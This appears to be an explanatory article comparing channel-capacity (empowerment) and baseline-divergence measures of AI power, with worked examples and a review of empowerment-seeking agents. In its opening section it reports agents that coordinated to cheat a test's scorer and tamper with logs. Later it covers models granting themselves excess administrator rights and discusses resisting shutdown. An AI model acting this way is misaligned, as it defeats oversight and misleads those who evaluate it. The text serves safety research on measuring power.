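# Channel capacity and divergence from a baseline as measures of AI power

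## What it means to measure an AI system's power

A measure of an AI system's power is a formula for how much the system can change, or does change, the world around it. Researchers in artificial life, reinforcement learning (the training of programs by reward) and AI safety have proposed many such measures, most of which belong to one of two families. Measures in the first family count the distinguishable outcomes a system could bring about. The best known of these is empowerment, which dates from 2005. Measures in the second family give the distance between what happens once the system acts and a baseline, which describes what would have happened otherwise. The two families can give completely different results for the same system.

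### Why a number is wanted

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives two reasons for measuring power. First, an AI system may be amassing power, and recognising this requires a way to measure it. Second, people may be losing power as AI systems take over the decisions around them, through many transfers that each look unremarkable.

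A case from July 2026 shows how hard it is to judge an AI system's power by eye. As part of a hacking test, OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents, AI models that operate a computer on their own, in separate sandboxes (sealed computing environments). The agents found an unsanctioned way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that they developed a universal cheat for the test within four hours, then coordinated for days to trick the scoring program into accepting it, and also tried to tamper with logs. An inventory of what each sandbox permitted would probably have missed this, because much of the gain came from the agents' contact with one another. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues more generally that the ability to detect a loss of control has fallen behind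 what AI systems can do.

The human side changes more slowly, and there is no obvious way to measure it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's loss of control as a build-up of local delegations, many of them sensible at the time. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) want to detect and quantify the process, but they concede that many social systems have no external reference point to measure against. They suggest proxies, such as the AI share of GDP, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mostly make, and the share of widely consumed culture that people still produce. These proxies are useful, but they record who does the work, and a person can delegate a lot of work without losing any say in the result. The two families of measures try to measure that say directly.

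### The vocabulary

An agent is anything that takes actions, whether a program, a robot or a person. The state is a description of the situation at one moment, and an action is one of the things the agent can do in it. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. The horizon is how many steps ahead we follow the consequences. For a thermostat, the state is the room's temperature, the actions are to heat or not to heat, and the policy might be "heat below 19 degrees". If an engineer cares about the next hour, the horizon is one hour.

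Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. If someone sets a light switch up or down at random with equal probability, the switch and the lamp share 1 bit if the wire works and 0 bits if it is broken. Mutual information also depends on the person's policy for setting the switch, so if they always leave it up, the 
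result is 0 bits even when the wire works.

Channel capacity removes that dependence. It is the largest mutual information between inputs and outputs that any choice of input probabilities can achieve:

C = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the action, p(a) is the probability of choosing action a, and S′ is the later state. The light switch has a capacity of 1 bit whether or not anyone flips it.

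KL divergence is a measure, in bits, of how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

KL divergence is not symmetric. A coin that always lands heads has a divergence of 1 bit from a fair coin, but a fair coin has an infinite divergence from a coin that always lands heads, because the fair coin sometimes lands tails and the other never does. Total variation is a simpler measure, defined as the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event, and it ranges from 0 to 1. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads nine times in ten are 0.4 apart, whichever one is the baseline.

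Consequences unfold over time, so an analyst also has to decide what counts as the outcome. It can be the state at the horizon, the whole sequence of states up to it, or the occupancy measure, which is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state taking each action. Discounting makes each step count for a little less than the one before. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first step carries a tenth of the total weight and the effective horizon is about ten steps.

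### Two questions

We can measure how much an AI system could make happen by looking only at the system and its surroundings, without a comparison to any other course of events. One such measure is empowerment, the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations or states. This capacity takes some care to compute when actions have uncertain results. When every action has a certain result, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable trajectories.

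The first family of measures needs no baseline, but it does need a convention for which outcomes count as distinguishable. A robot arm that can stop anywhere along a metre of rail has 10 outcomes if its position is recorded to the nearest ten centimetres and 1,000 if it is recorded to the nearest millimetre. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore requires anyone who compares the empowerment of two systems to report the resolution and hold it fixed.

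Measuring how much a system changes what would have happened requires a comparison, and political scientists worked on this problem long before anyone applied it to machines. In *The Concept of Power* (1957), Robert Dahl proposed that one person, A, has power over another, B, insofar as A can make B act differently from how B would have acted anyway. He imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would credit him with power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman at an intersection who orders the traffic to turn evidently has some power over the drivers, because most of them would have gone straight.

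Dahl measured A's power over B as M = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is the probability that B responds in a certain way when A acts, and p₂ is the probability of the same response when A does not act. In his example, a student named Jones has a 1 in 100 chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. A polite request leaves that chance unchanged, so M is 0. A threat to fail Jones raises it to 99 in 100, so M is 0.98. When the response is a yes or no, the absolute value of M equals the total variation distance between the probability distributions of B's response with and without A's act. M is negative when A's act makes the response less likely, as when a father asks his son to mow the lawn and the request leads the son to go swimming instead.

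The professor's threat can also be treated as a channel, with a capacity of about 0.92 bits. The two inputs are threatening and not threatening, the two outputs are reading and not reading, and the output is wrong once in a hundred times for either input. The professor has nearly complete power over one yes-or-no matter by both families of measures. The results match because Dahl's baseline, in which A does nothing, is one of A's options.

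*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) applies Dahl's idea to AI almost unchanged. The AI can only give advice, and its power is the largest total variation it could produce between a person's occupancy measure with its advice and their occupancy measure under their own default behaviour. Oberman describes Dahl's definition as a prose version of this measure.

Dahl also ran into two difficulties that affect the measurement of AI power. He called one of them the chameleon. He and two colleagues ranked 34 United States senators by influence using only roll-call votes, so a senator who took no position beforehand, guessed how the majority would vote, and voted the same way would have ranked at the top. An AI assistant that recommends whatever its user was about to choose anyway is a chameleon in this sense. Mutual information between its advice and the user's decisions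 would be high in the logs, even though the advice didn't influence the decisions. Both families of measures depend on what happens when the system's action changes, and a record of actions and outcomes occurring together may not contain that information.

The other difficulty is comparability. Dahl could get ten students to turn up for a Friday afternoon examination, and the New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the time limit. He thought it was impossible to say who had more power until someone decided to treat the two cases as comparable. Bits and total variation have the same problem. One bit of control over a desk lamp counts the same as one bit of control over a dam, and Oberman concedes that a trivial change and a catastrophic one can have the same total variation from the baseline.

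### Two systems with buttons

The simplest case in which the two families of measures give different results involves two imaginary machines. System A has four buttons, each of which always produces a different outcome. System B can do only one thing, which it does as soon as someone switches it on, producing an outcome that would not have occurred otherwise.

System A can bring about four distinguishable outcomes, so its capacity is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Its total variation depends on the baseline, which is what would have happened without it. If the baseline is one certain outcome, System A can press a button that leads to a different one. This lowers the probability of the baseline outcome from 1 to 0, so the largest total variation is 1. If the baseline is instead a random choice among the same four outcomes, each with probability 0.25, pressing a button raises the probability of one outcome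 from 0.25 to 1, and the largest total variation is 0.75. System A is the same in both cases, but its total variation is lower in the second because the world might have reached the same outcome without it.

System B has only one possible outcome, so its channel capacity is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An observer who knows how it is built learns nothing by watching it act. Yet that outcome has probability 0 in the baseline and probability 1 once the machine is on, so its total variation is 1, the highest possible score. If the outcome is that a warehouse burns down, zero seems an absurd measure of how much the machine matters. Oberman accepts that a deviation measure gives the power to destroy the same weight as the power to help, and defends this for a measure of threat, but grants that it departs from the everyday idea of power as having options.

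System B has a channel capacity of zero because it cannot choose to stay idle. If it could, it would have two distinguishable outcomes and a capacity of 1 bit. The baseline for System B is a world in which nobody switched it on, but its owner makes that choice. Much of the disagreement between the families of measures depends on who decides whether the system runs.

### Having, exercising and seeking power

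In ordinary speech, "power" covers having options, having an effect, and trying to get more of either. A prime minister with a large majority has power, in the sense of options, even on a day when the government does nothing. A virus has a very large effect but almost no options. A clerk seeking a promotion is trying to gain power but may not have options or an effect yet.

Capacity measures the options available to an agent in its situation. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe the policy that achieves the maximum in the formula as a way to score the state, not a model of what an agent will do. If System A presses the first button every time, its capacity is still 2 bits, but its realised information, the mutual information between actions and outcomes under the policy it actually follows, is 0.

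*Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes among the control an agent could have in principle, the control it believes it has, and what it can actually do. If System A wrongly believed that its third and fourth buttons duplicated the first, it would believe its capacity was 1 bit. This gap matters for a safety estimate because an agent that discovers what its buttons do gains usable power without any change in its permissions.

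Divergence from a baseline can be realised or reachable. Realised divergence measures the system's effect, which is how far its actual behaviour moves outcomes from the baseline. Reachable divergence is how far the system could move outcomes under its most disruptive policy, so it measures an ability, as channel capacity does. Oberman's definition uses reachable divergence.

A system can also control outcomes without changing how often they occur. Suppose System A presses its four buttons at random, each a quarter of the time, in the world whose baseline is uniform over the four outcomes. System A's choice determines every outcome, so the realised information is the full 2 bits. But each outcome occurs exactly as often as it would have anyway, so the realised divergence is 0.

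The distinction between capacities and outcomes also applies to people's loss of power. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) defined this loss by outcomes and looked for signs of it in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude. In one of their examples, a person asks an AI to draft a public comment on a building project and submits a text that fails to reflect what they think. By the paper's definition, the person has lost something that matters, even though a capacity measure would show no loss because they could still have written their own comment.

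Power-seeking is a kind of behavior, and no single score from either family of measures captures it. Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, define it as attempts to acquire resources, evade oversight or resist termination beyond what the assigned task needs. Their benchmark puts language models in charge of a Linux computer and compares what each model takes with the minimum the task requires. One task is to create a user account with read-only access to the system logs. A model that creates the account and also grants itself unrestricted administrator rights has exceeded the minimum. If the task had been to set up those rights, the same command would have raised the model's capacity by the same amount but would not have counted as power-seeking. Across seven models and 2,800 tasks, the corrected rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 percent, depending on the model.

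The fact that power would be useful to an agent also does not show that the agent will pursue it. Several theorems try to connect the two, but Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that such arguments often conflate three claims: that power would help with a wide range of goals, that agents will therefore pursue it, and that they will pursue it to a catastrophic degree. Money would serve many of Thorstad's own goals, for example, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank. Suppose System A adds a fifth button to its four. A monitor that tracks capacity will register a rise from 2 bits to about 2.32, but judging whether System A was seeking power also requires knowing what it was supposed to be doing and whether four buttons were enough.

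## Empowerment: power as channel capacity

Empowerment began as an idea about animals. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted one quantity that would cover the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account, all of which give their owner more options. They borrowed from the board game Othello, where strategy improved once players began to value mobility, the number of moves open to them. A count of available actions can mislead because two actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions, and channel capacity deals with both problems.

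### The definition

Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent by its actuator, through which it acts, and its sensor, through which it perceives. The rest of the world lies in between. The agent carries out a sequence of n actions, written Aⁿ, and then reads its sensor, S. Its n-step empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the sequence to the reading:

E = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S at time t+n)

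Here t is the time when the sequence starts, and p(aⁿ) is the probability of choosing the sequence aⁿ. An agent with five actions and a horizon of three steps has 5³ = 125 possible sequences. The world determines how likely each reading is after each sequence, so the maximisation changes only the probabilities of the sequences.

Those likelihoods have to come from intervention. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in *Empowerment – An Introduction* that an observed correlation between actions and readings is not enough, and someone has to set the action from outside and see what changes. Under this requirement, the chameleon assistant's capacity is 0 if the user's choices stay the same when an experimenter swaps in random recommendations.

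A robot in a maze shows how the maximising probabilities can be used to score a situation without predicting behaviour. The robot can move one cell north, south, east or west, or stay put, and its horizon is one step. At a crossroads it has five possible results. Giving each action a probability of one fifth maximises the score, at log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. In a dead end, three of the four moves run into a wall, so the robot can only back out or stay, and the score is 1 bit. A robot built to seek empowerment would compare the two scores, go to the crossroads and stay there, even though the crossroads score is calculated as if it acted at random.

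### Computing the capacity

When actions have uncertain results, the usual way to compute channel capacity is an algorithm that Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published independently in 1972. Suppose a crane has two commands, left and right, and each moves the load the wrong way one time in ten. The algorithm finds the largest possible mutual information between the command and where the load ends up.

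The algorithm starts from a guess, say left with probability 0.8 and right with probability 0.2. Any guess works as long as no probability is zero, because the algorithm updates probabilities by multiplying them, so a zero would stay zero. With this guess, the load ends up on the left with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and on the right with probability 0.26.

The next step is to compute, for each command, the KL divergence of its own results from this overall mix:

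d(left) = 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.74) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.26) ≈ 0.116 bits

d(right) = 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.74) + 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.26) ≈ 1.324 bits

The average of these two numbers, weighted by the probabilities of the commands, is the mutual information under the current guess: 0.8 × 0.116 + 0.2 × 1.324 ≈ 0.358 bits. The command "right" has the higher divergence because it is rarely chosen, so its usual result is uncommon overall. The algorithm gives it more weight by multiplying each command's probability by 2 to the power of its divergence. This gives 0.867 and 0.501, which are rescaled to 0.634 and 0.366 to add up to 1. Then the calculation repeats.

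| Round | P(left) | P(right) | d(left) | d(right) | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.116 | 1.324 | 0.358 |
| 1 | 0.634 | 0.366 | 0.314 | 0.816 | 0.498 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.450 | 0.443 | 0.628 | 0.526 |
| 3 | 0.518 | 0.482 | 0.498 | 0.565 | 0.530 |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.531 |

At an even split the two divergences are equal, so the probabilities stop changing, and the capacity is about 0.53 bits. The 10 percent failure rate reduces the capacity by nearly half a bit because a failure looks exactly like the other command succeeding. If the crane stopped when it failed, and the sensor showed this, the capacity would be 0.9 bits.

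In a deterministic world we can skip all of this and use the rule from the four-button machine, the logarithm of the number of distinguishable outcomes. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the reading minus the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. If every action has a certain result, no uncertainty remains, so mutual information equals the uncertainty about the reading. This is greatest when all N reachable readings are equally likely, at log₂ N bits. Salge and colleagues apply the rule to a robot in a maze of ten by ten cells, with a horizon of five steps. The robot can choose from 5⁵ = 3,125 action sequences, but its empowerment lies between 3.46 and 5.52 bits, which correspond to 11 and 46 reachable cells. On an open floor it could reach 61 cells, for 5.93 bits.

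### Acting with and without feedback

Under the 2005 definition, the agent commits to its whole sequence of actions in advance, which engineers call open-loop control. In closed-loop control, the agent looks at its sensor between actions and adapts. Suppose a fair coin toss determines which of two buttons will light a lamp, and an indicator shows the result. If the agent has to pick a button before the toss, the lamp lights half the time whichever button it picks, so the open-loop capacity from button to lamp is 0. If the agent can look at the indicator first, it has one policy that always lights the lamp and another that always keeps it dark, so the capacity from policy to lamp is 1 bit.

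Philippe Capdepuy built feedback into the definition in his 2011 doctoral thesis. He used directed information, which James Massey had introduced in 1990:

I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ) = Σᵢ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

Each term is the information that the actions so far give about the newest observation Oᵢ, beyond what the earlier observations already gave. Ordinary mutual information between the two sequences would be too high, because an agent that reacts to what it sees also carries information from its observations into its actions. Without feedback the two quantities are equal, so directed information can be used in both cases. *Directed Information* (2026) notes that capacity with feedback then differs from capacity without it only in the set of input rules that the maximisation covers. An open-loop sequence is a policy that ignores observations, so adding feedback cannot lower the capacity. Ruiz-Serra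 and colleagues use the closed-loop form over the whole trajectory, where the limit is the number of steps times the logarithm of the number of actions, so ten steps with four available actions give at most 20 bits.

Salge and colleagues guessed in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most scenarios but take much more computation. The first part looks doubtful for today's AI agents, since a coding agent that could not read an error message before typing its next command would get very little done. But feedback does take much more computation, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the horizon. *Shannon meets Gödel-Tarski-Löb* (2026) also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every channel with finitely many internal states, whether its long-run feedback capacity reaches a given threshold. Fixing a finite horizon avoids this problem.

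### Capacity and realised information

Unlike capacity, realised information depends on the agent's policy, and it can never exceed the capacity. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls realised information "effective empowerment" and capacity "potential empowerment". Its example is a hiker on a summit with many trails leading down. The hiker has a high capacity, but the realised information is high only if the hiker takes different trails on different occasions. In the crane example, an operator who sends the load left 80 percent of the time realises 0.358 of the available 0.531 bits.

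An agent that pursues goals will usually leave most of its capacity unused. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that an agent with N possible goals needs at most log₂ N bits. With four goals and a capacity of 20 bits, it leaves at least 18 bits unused. An agent that pursues one goal by a fixed rule realises zero bits, however effective it is. Low realised information is therefore no evidence of low power. This complicates auditing an AI system from its logs, which record only what the system did under the policy it had.

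### Estimates for large worlds

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs the probability of every outcome after every sequence of actions, which is infeasible to compute for a robot with a camera, so researchers have looked for approximations. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) replaced the exact sums with averages over random samples. *Efficient Empowerment* (Karl, Bayer and van der Smagt, 2015) assumed bell-shaped distributions of outcomes, for which the KL divergence has a simple formula.

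Variational estimates rely on a decoder, a model that looks at the outcome and guesses the action. If q(a | s) is the probability that the decoder gives to action a after outcome s, then

I(A; S) ≥ H(A) + average of log₂ q(A | S)

where H(A) is the uncertainty about the action before anyone sees the outcome. For the crane with an even split of commands, H(A) is 1 bit. A decoder that puts 90 percent on the matching command gives the exact answer of 0.531 bits. One that puts only 60 percent on it gives 0.20 bits, although the crane is the same. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2015) tested a bound of this kind on images of 20 by 20 pixels. In a world of two rooms, the estimates had a correlation of 1.00 with the exact values.

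Contrastive estimates use a classifier instead. The classifier receives an outcome and a batch of skills, which are policies with labels, and tries to pick the skill that produced the outcome. The more often it succeeds, the more distinguishable the skills are. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to get a lower bound on closed-loop capacity in worlds far too large for exact methods. With one version of the estimator, however, the estimate was high for a simulated ant with many joints because it had learned tiny movements that the classifier could tell apart, although the ant did nothing of interest.

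A more basic difficulty is that most estimators measure the information of the current policy, which can fall far below the capacity. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and counts the main estimator for language-model agents among them. Its own method learns from stored trajectories and searches for the policy that would maximise this information. For safety work, underestimates are worse than overestimates, because an auditor who gets a low estimate cannot tell whether the system has little power or the estimator failed to detect it.

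### Plasticity

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, extend the definition to any two stretches of time. An analyst can pick the actions from step a to step b and the observations from step c to step d:

E = max over λ in Λ of I(A from a to b → O from c to d)

Here λ is an agent and Λ is the set of agents under consideration. With this definition, we can ask how much an agent's actions in the morning could affect what it observes in the afternoon. Abel and colleagues present the definitions of Klyubin and Capdepuy as special cases.

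Plasticity is the counterpart of empowerment in the opposite direction. It is the directed information from an agent's observations to its actions, maximised over a set of environments, and it measures how much the agent's experience can change what it does. A program that prints the same line whatever happens has no plasticity. In this framework an environment also receives signals and sends signals back, so the agent and environment can exchange roles, and an agent's empowerment always equals the plasticity of its environment. If Alice and Bob play poker, Alice's influence on Bob's play equals Bob's plasticity towards Alice. Similarly, one could measure an AI system's influence on its user's behaviour by measuring how much the user responds to the system.

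Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent cannot maximise both quantities over the same pair of time windows, because their sum has an upper limit. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lamp and a lever. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the lamp changes at random, so the mouse cannot predict the changes, and each one may alter its behaviour. In the room at the other end, the lever fully controls the lamp, so the mouse has the most influence, but the lamp can no longer surprise it.

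### Does the measure need a reference point?

An empowerment score depends on four choices: the sensor, the set of actions, the horizon, and how finely outcomes are distinguished. The last of these changed the score of the robot arm on its rail, and together the four can affect a score more than the agent does. This makes empowerment less universal than its supporters often suggest when they point out that it needs no baseline or list of goals.

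Salge and colleagues describe an agent on a grid that can push a box. If its sensor shows only its own position, its five-step score is the same everywhere. If the sensor also shows the box, the score rises near the box, although the agent can do nothing new. The number of different readings a sensor can give also limits the score. Klyubin and colleagues evolved sensors with at most 20 readings for an agent near the source of a signal. The best sensors scored 4.32 bits, the maximum for 20 readings (log₂ 20). When they fixed a sensor with 16 readings and evolved the actions instead, the best score was 4.00 bits, again the maximum (log₂ 16).

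The set of actions is hard to specify for software. Limiting an agent's memory, computing power or body shrinks the set Λ and can lower its capacity, but an agent may be able to take more actions than it is permitted to, as OpenAI's agents could in July 2026.

A longer horizon raises the score but can also make it useless for comparing positions. With a horizon of one step, the maze robot has at most five possible results. With a horizon of 100 steps, it can reach every cell from every other cell, so every position, whether a dead end or a crossroads, scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. The same thing happens if the sensor records every action the robot has taken. All sequences are then distinguishable, so a horizon of five steps gives 11.6 bits everywhere. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because all-knowing and all-powerful beings have no reason to prefer one situation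 to another.

The choice of how finely to distinguish outcomes is the easiest to abuse. Suppose a controller can open or close the gate of a dam, which gives it two outcomes and 1 bit. If it can also choose the colour of a lamp on the control panel whenever the gate is closed, three colours give it four outcomes and 2 bits, and 1,023 colours give it 1,024 outcomes and 10 bits. The lamp's colour makes no difference to anyone downstream. Yet a controller that can set the flow to four levels, each with a different effect on the valley, has only 2 bits. The extra outcomes would add nothing if the colour varied at random, because capacity measures only the differences that the controller's actions make.

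A continuous world has no natural limit on how finely states can be distinguished, so researchers add noise to set one. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds it to the sensor to keep the capacity finite. For a single bell-shaped signal, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + r), where r is the ratio of signal power to noise power. A ratio of 15 gives 2 bits. Halving the noise amplitude raises the ratio to 60 and the score to 2.97 bits, although the agent is no more capable than before. Garg and colleagues point out that without noise, if an agent has a fixed number of skills and their paths never meet, the score is at its maximum however close together the paths are.

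### Outcomes that matter and outcomes that do not

Even with all four choices settled, the formula does not depend on what an outcome is worth. In a talk recorded in Hadi's notes, *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment (David Abel)*, Abel acknowledges that the framework leaves out goals. This may not matter if an agent that can do many things can usually do something useful.

Ji and colleagues prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that this hope is partly right. They consider a world with separate states and give each state an independent random reward on a suitable scale. An agent that learns the rewards and then picks its best skill gets, on average, at least about half the mutual information between skills and outcomes, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). So when any outcome might turn out to be the valuable one, capacity guarantees some benefit.

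But the guarantee does not rank situations, and an agent with lower capacity can get a higher average reward. In a variant of one of their examples, one agent can reach either of two outcomes without fail, so its capacity is 1 bit. Another agent can aim at any of three outcomes, but it hits its target 80 percent of the time and lands on each of the others 10 percent of the time, so its capacity is 0.66 bits. If the rewards are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the agent with three outcomes gets 0.59 on average and the agent with two gets 0.56.

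The guarantee also disappears once rewards have some structure. Ji and colleagues show that if nearby states have similar rewards, an agent can have unlimited capacity and gain almost nothing from it, since it may have endless distinguishable skills that all end in nearly the same place. The same can happen when only some outcomes matter and the agent controls others, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also find with a board of useless toggles. A high score in a safety estimate may therefore reflect control over things that don't matter.

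Defenders of the measure reply that the agent's body determines these choices. A bat's ears and wings, for example, determine what it can perceive and do, whether or not a researcher is studying it. Klyubin and colleagues consider the measure's greatest strength to be that nobody has to assign meaning to the states of sensors and actuators from outside. Salge and colleagues add that an agent can compute its score knowing only how its immediate surroundings work. None of the choices specifies a reward or a default course of events.

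This is a good answer for an animal or a robot with a fixed body. It is less convincing for a language-model agent, whose developers can add or remove tools in an afternoon and whose "sensor" is whatever record an evaluator decides to keep. Another drawback of tying the measure to the agent's own senses is that it ignores effects the agent can't perceive. Klyubin and colleagues mention that a neurosurgeon may notice that you can make a particular neuron fire, but if you never perceive the result, it does not count towards your empowerment. By the same rule, an AI system's ability to poison a river would not count if the system had no way to observe the river. The evaluator can replace the agent's sensor with outcomes that people care about, and the formula works just as well, but then the evaluator decides what counts, rather than the agent's body determining it.

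## How agents that maximise empowerment behave

A programmer can build an agent that tries to increase its empowerment. In the simplest, greedy method, the agent predicts at each turn where each available action would lead, estimates the empowerment of each resulting situation, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Researchers have built such agents in grid worlds, simulated robots and games. We can compare their behaviour with the fear that a power-seeking AI system will keep its options open, avoid dead ends, gain control of objects and limit what others can do.

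These agents pursue empowerment because their designers gave them that objective. Their behaviour shows what high empowerment looks like, but it isn't evidence that an agent built for another purpose would pursue empowerment.

### Keeping options open

In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted a rule that would help an animal or robot with no particular task. They suggested that anyone who doesn't know what to do should choose actions that lead to higher status and more money, power and control. They summarised this as "keep your options open". They meant it as sensible advice, but AI safety researchers worry about AI systems behaving in roughly this way.

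In that paper, Klyubin and colleagues calculated the empowerment of each position in two small worlds, but had no agent act on the results. In the ten-by-ten maze, empowerment over ten steps ranged from 4.50 to 6.41 bits. Positions with high empowerment tended to have a short average distance to the rest of the maze, so an agent that moved towards higher empowerment would leave the dead ends and stay somewhere central.

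Later agents moved, but with much the same result. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues trained a simulated ant in a walled arena. One policy looked for situations with high empowerment. A set of skills then started from wherever that policy had taken the ant, to estimate how much the ant could do from there. The ant walked to the middle of the arena and stayed there, whereas under two earlier methods it barely moved.

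In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone had empowerment-maximising agents control three simulated machines. The first was a pole attached to a motor too weak to lift it in a single swing. The agent had five levels of force and a horizon of three steps, so it considered 125 action sequences in each situation. It swung the pole back and forth to build up energy, then raised it upright and kept it balanced. A controller computed specifically for that task did almost the same. The second machine, a bicycle, stayed up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles, again with a horizon of three steps. The third was a two-part gymnast that hangs from a bar and can bend only at the hips. With a horizon of five steps, it swung itself up and held a handstand.

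The agents received no reward for staying upright. A fallen bicycle stays down whatever the rider does, so its empowerment is zero. An upright pole is unstable, so slightly different commands soon lead to very different positions, which makes its empowerment high. Jung and colleagues describe the bicycle, pole and gymnast problems as survival tasks, in which the agent has to avoid states where it can no longer do anything. They accept that the method would fail if the goal were to hold the pole at a slant. They also chose the horizon and the amount of noise for each task by trial and error. The gymnast's handstand is partly a result of their design, because they gave it a ready-made balancing action that works only near that position.

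### Avoiding death

Klyubin and colleagues suggested treating a dead agent as one whose actions all have the same effect, which gives it an empowerment of zero. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, tested this in a block world inspired by Minecraft. The agent had twelve actions, including some for moving and others for picking up, placing or destroying a block, and it could carry one block at a time. Its horizon of 15 steps allows about 15 quadrillion sequences of actions, so the program tried 1,000 random ones and counted the different places where the agent ended up.

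In a world 8 blocks long, 3 wide and 7 high, lava spread from one corner every five turns and killed the agent on contact. At first the lava cut off only a few places, and the agents kept digging and moving blocks. As it came closer, they most often put down a block at the level of the lava and stood on it. Others dug a cave, closed its roof and extended it with tunnels, and some held the lava back with a dam and a trench. No agent died in about 50 trials.

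This is a small-scale version of the argument that a capable AI system would resist being switched off because it could do nothing afterwards. The agents had no separate penalty for dying. But they had an exact model of their world, including where the lava would flow and what it would do to them, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent would learn to avoid death if it first had to discover how its world worked. Ji and colleagues provide some evidence on that point from Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, where their agents learned by playing. The trained agents dodged and killed zombies and skeletons.

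### Gaining control of objects

Klyubin and colleagues' other small world was the grid with a box. A box that the agent can't move lowers the five-step score of nearby cells from 5.93 bits to as little as 5.86, because it blocks some routes. A box that the agent can see and push raises the score to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations of the agent's position and the box's. An agent that maximised this score would avoid fixed obstacles and seek out anything it could move.

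Ji and colleagues observed this in simulated robots. When they based the score only on the position of a ball, the ant robot walked to the ball instead of to the middle of the arena, then used its skills to kick the ball in different directions. In another simulation, a robot gripper moved behind three cubes and waited there until it switched to its skills, which it used to knock the cubes about.

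Empowerment is often highest just before an agent commits to an action, so an agent that maximises only empowerment may gain access to things and then avoid using them. Garg and colleagues estimated empowerment over the course of recorded behaviour. Their estimate rose as an ant approached a ball, dropped sharply when the ant kicked the ball away, and rose again as the ant caught up. It also fell when a robot arm lifted a block, because the gripper had to stay closed to hold the block.

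Salge and colleagues also observed agents that rebuilt their surroundings. One started in the smaller part of a world divided by a stream of lava. Within 50 turns, it had picked up a block, placed it over the lava and crossed to the larger part. The agent chose each action by comparing only the situations one action ahead, so Salge and colleagues infer that each step towards the bridge must have raised its score a little. The world had only 150 positions, and a benefit more than about 15 steps away would not have affected the agent's choices, so the result provides little evidence about long-term accumulation of power.

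The most elaborate behaviour comes from Crafter, a game with 22 achievements, such as collecting a material or making a tool. After a billion steps of training without any reward from the game, Ji and colleagues' agents unlocked seven or eight achievements in each run. The best earlier method that explored without outside rewards had reached about 5.5. The agents gathered wood and saplings, placed a crafting table and used it to make tools. Early in training they also built small houses out of plants and tables at night, when enemies appear. Ji and colleagues also trained an agent only to stay alive. It learned to survive but not to craft, so maximising empowerment produced more than self-preservation.

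The agent acquires resources, as people who worry about power-seeking often predict AI systems will, but this is partly a result of how Ji and colleagues set up the measure. They counted only changes in the agent's inventory, because rewarding control over its own health or hunger could have encouraged skills for making itself ill. Gathering materials was therefore the most direct way to raise the score. The fighting and the houses are better evidence of an indirect drive, since they do not simply fill the inventory, though the main examples each come from a single training run.

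The same drive can also produce pointless behaviour. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that becomes obsessed with flipping a switch with many settings, because the switch is easy to control and gives predictable feedback. This is an argument, not an experiment, but it fits the dam controller whose score rose with the number of colours on its control panel. Such an agent would score highly on empowerment but would not be a threat unless someone tried to take the switch away.

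### Limiting other agents

Most of these agents were alone in their worlds, so nobody could see how they would treat others. Salge and colleagues came close to testing this when they compared three kinds of agent in a world of 3 by 3 by 8 blocks, with earth in the lowest five layers. An agent that could climb dug down and used the earth to build staircases. An agent that could fly removed the blocks because they only got in its way. An agent that could do neither mostly stayed where it was, because it couldn't climb out of a hole.

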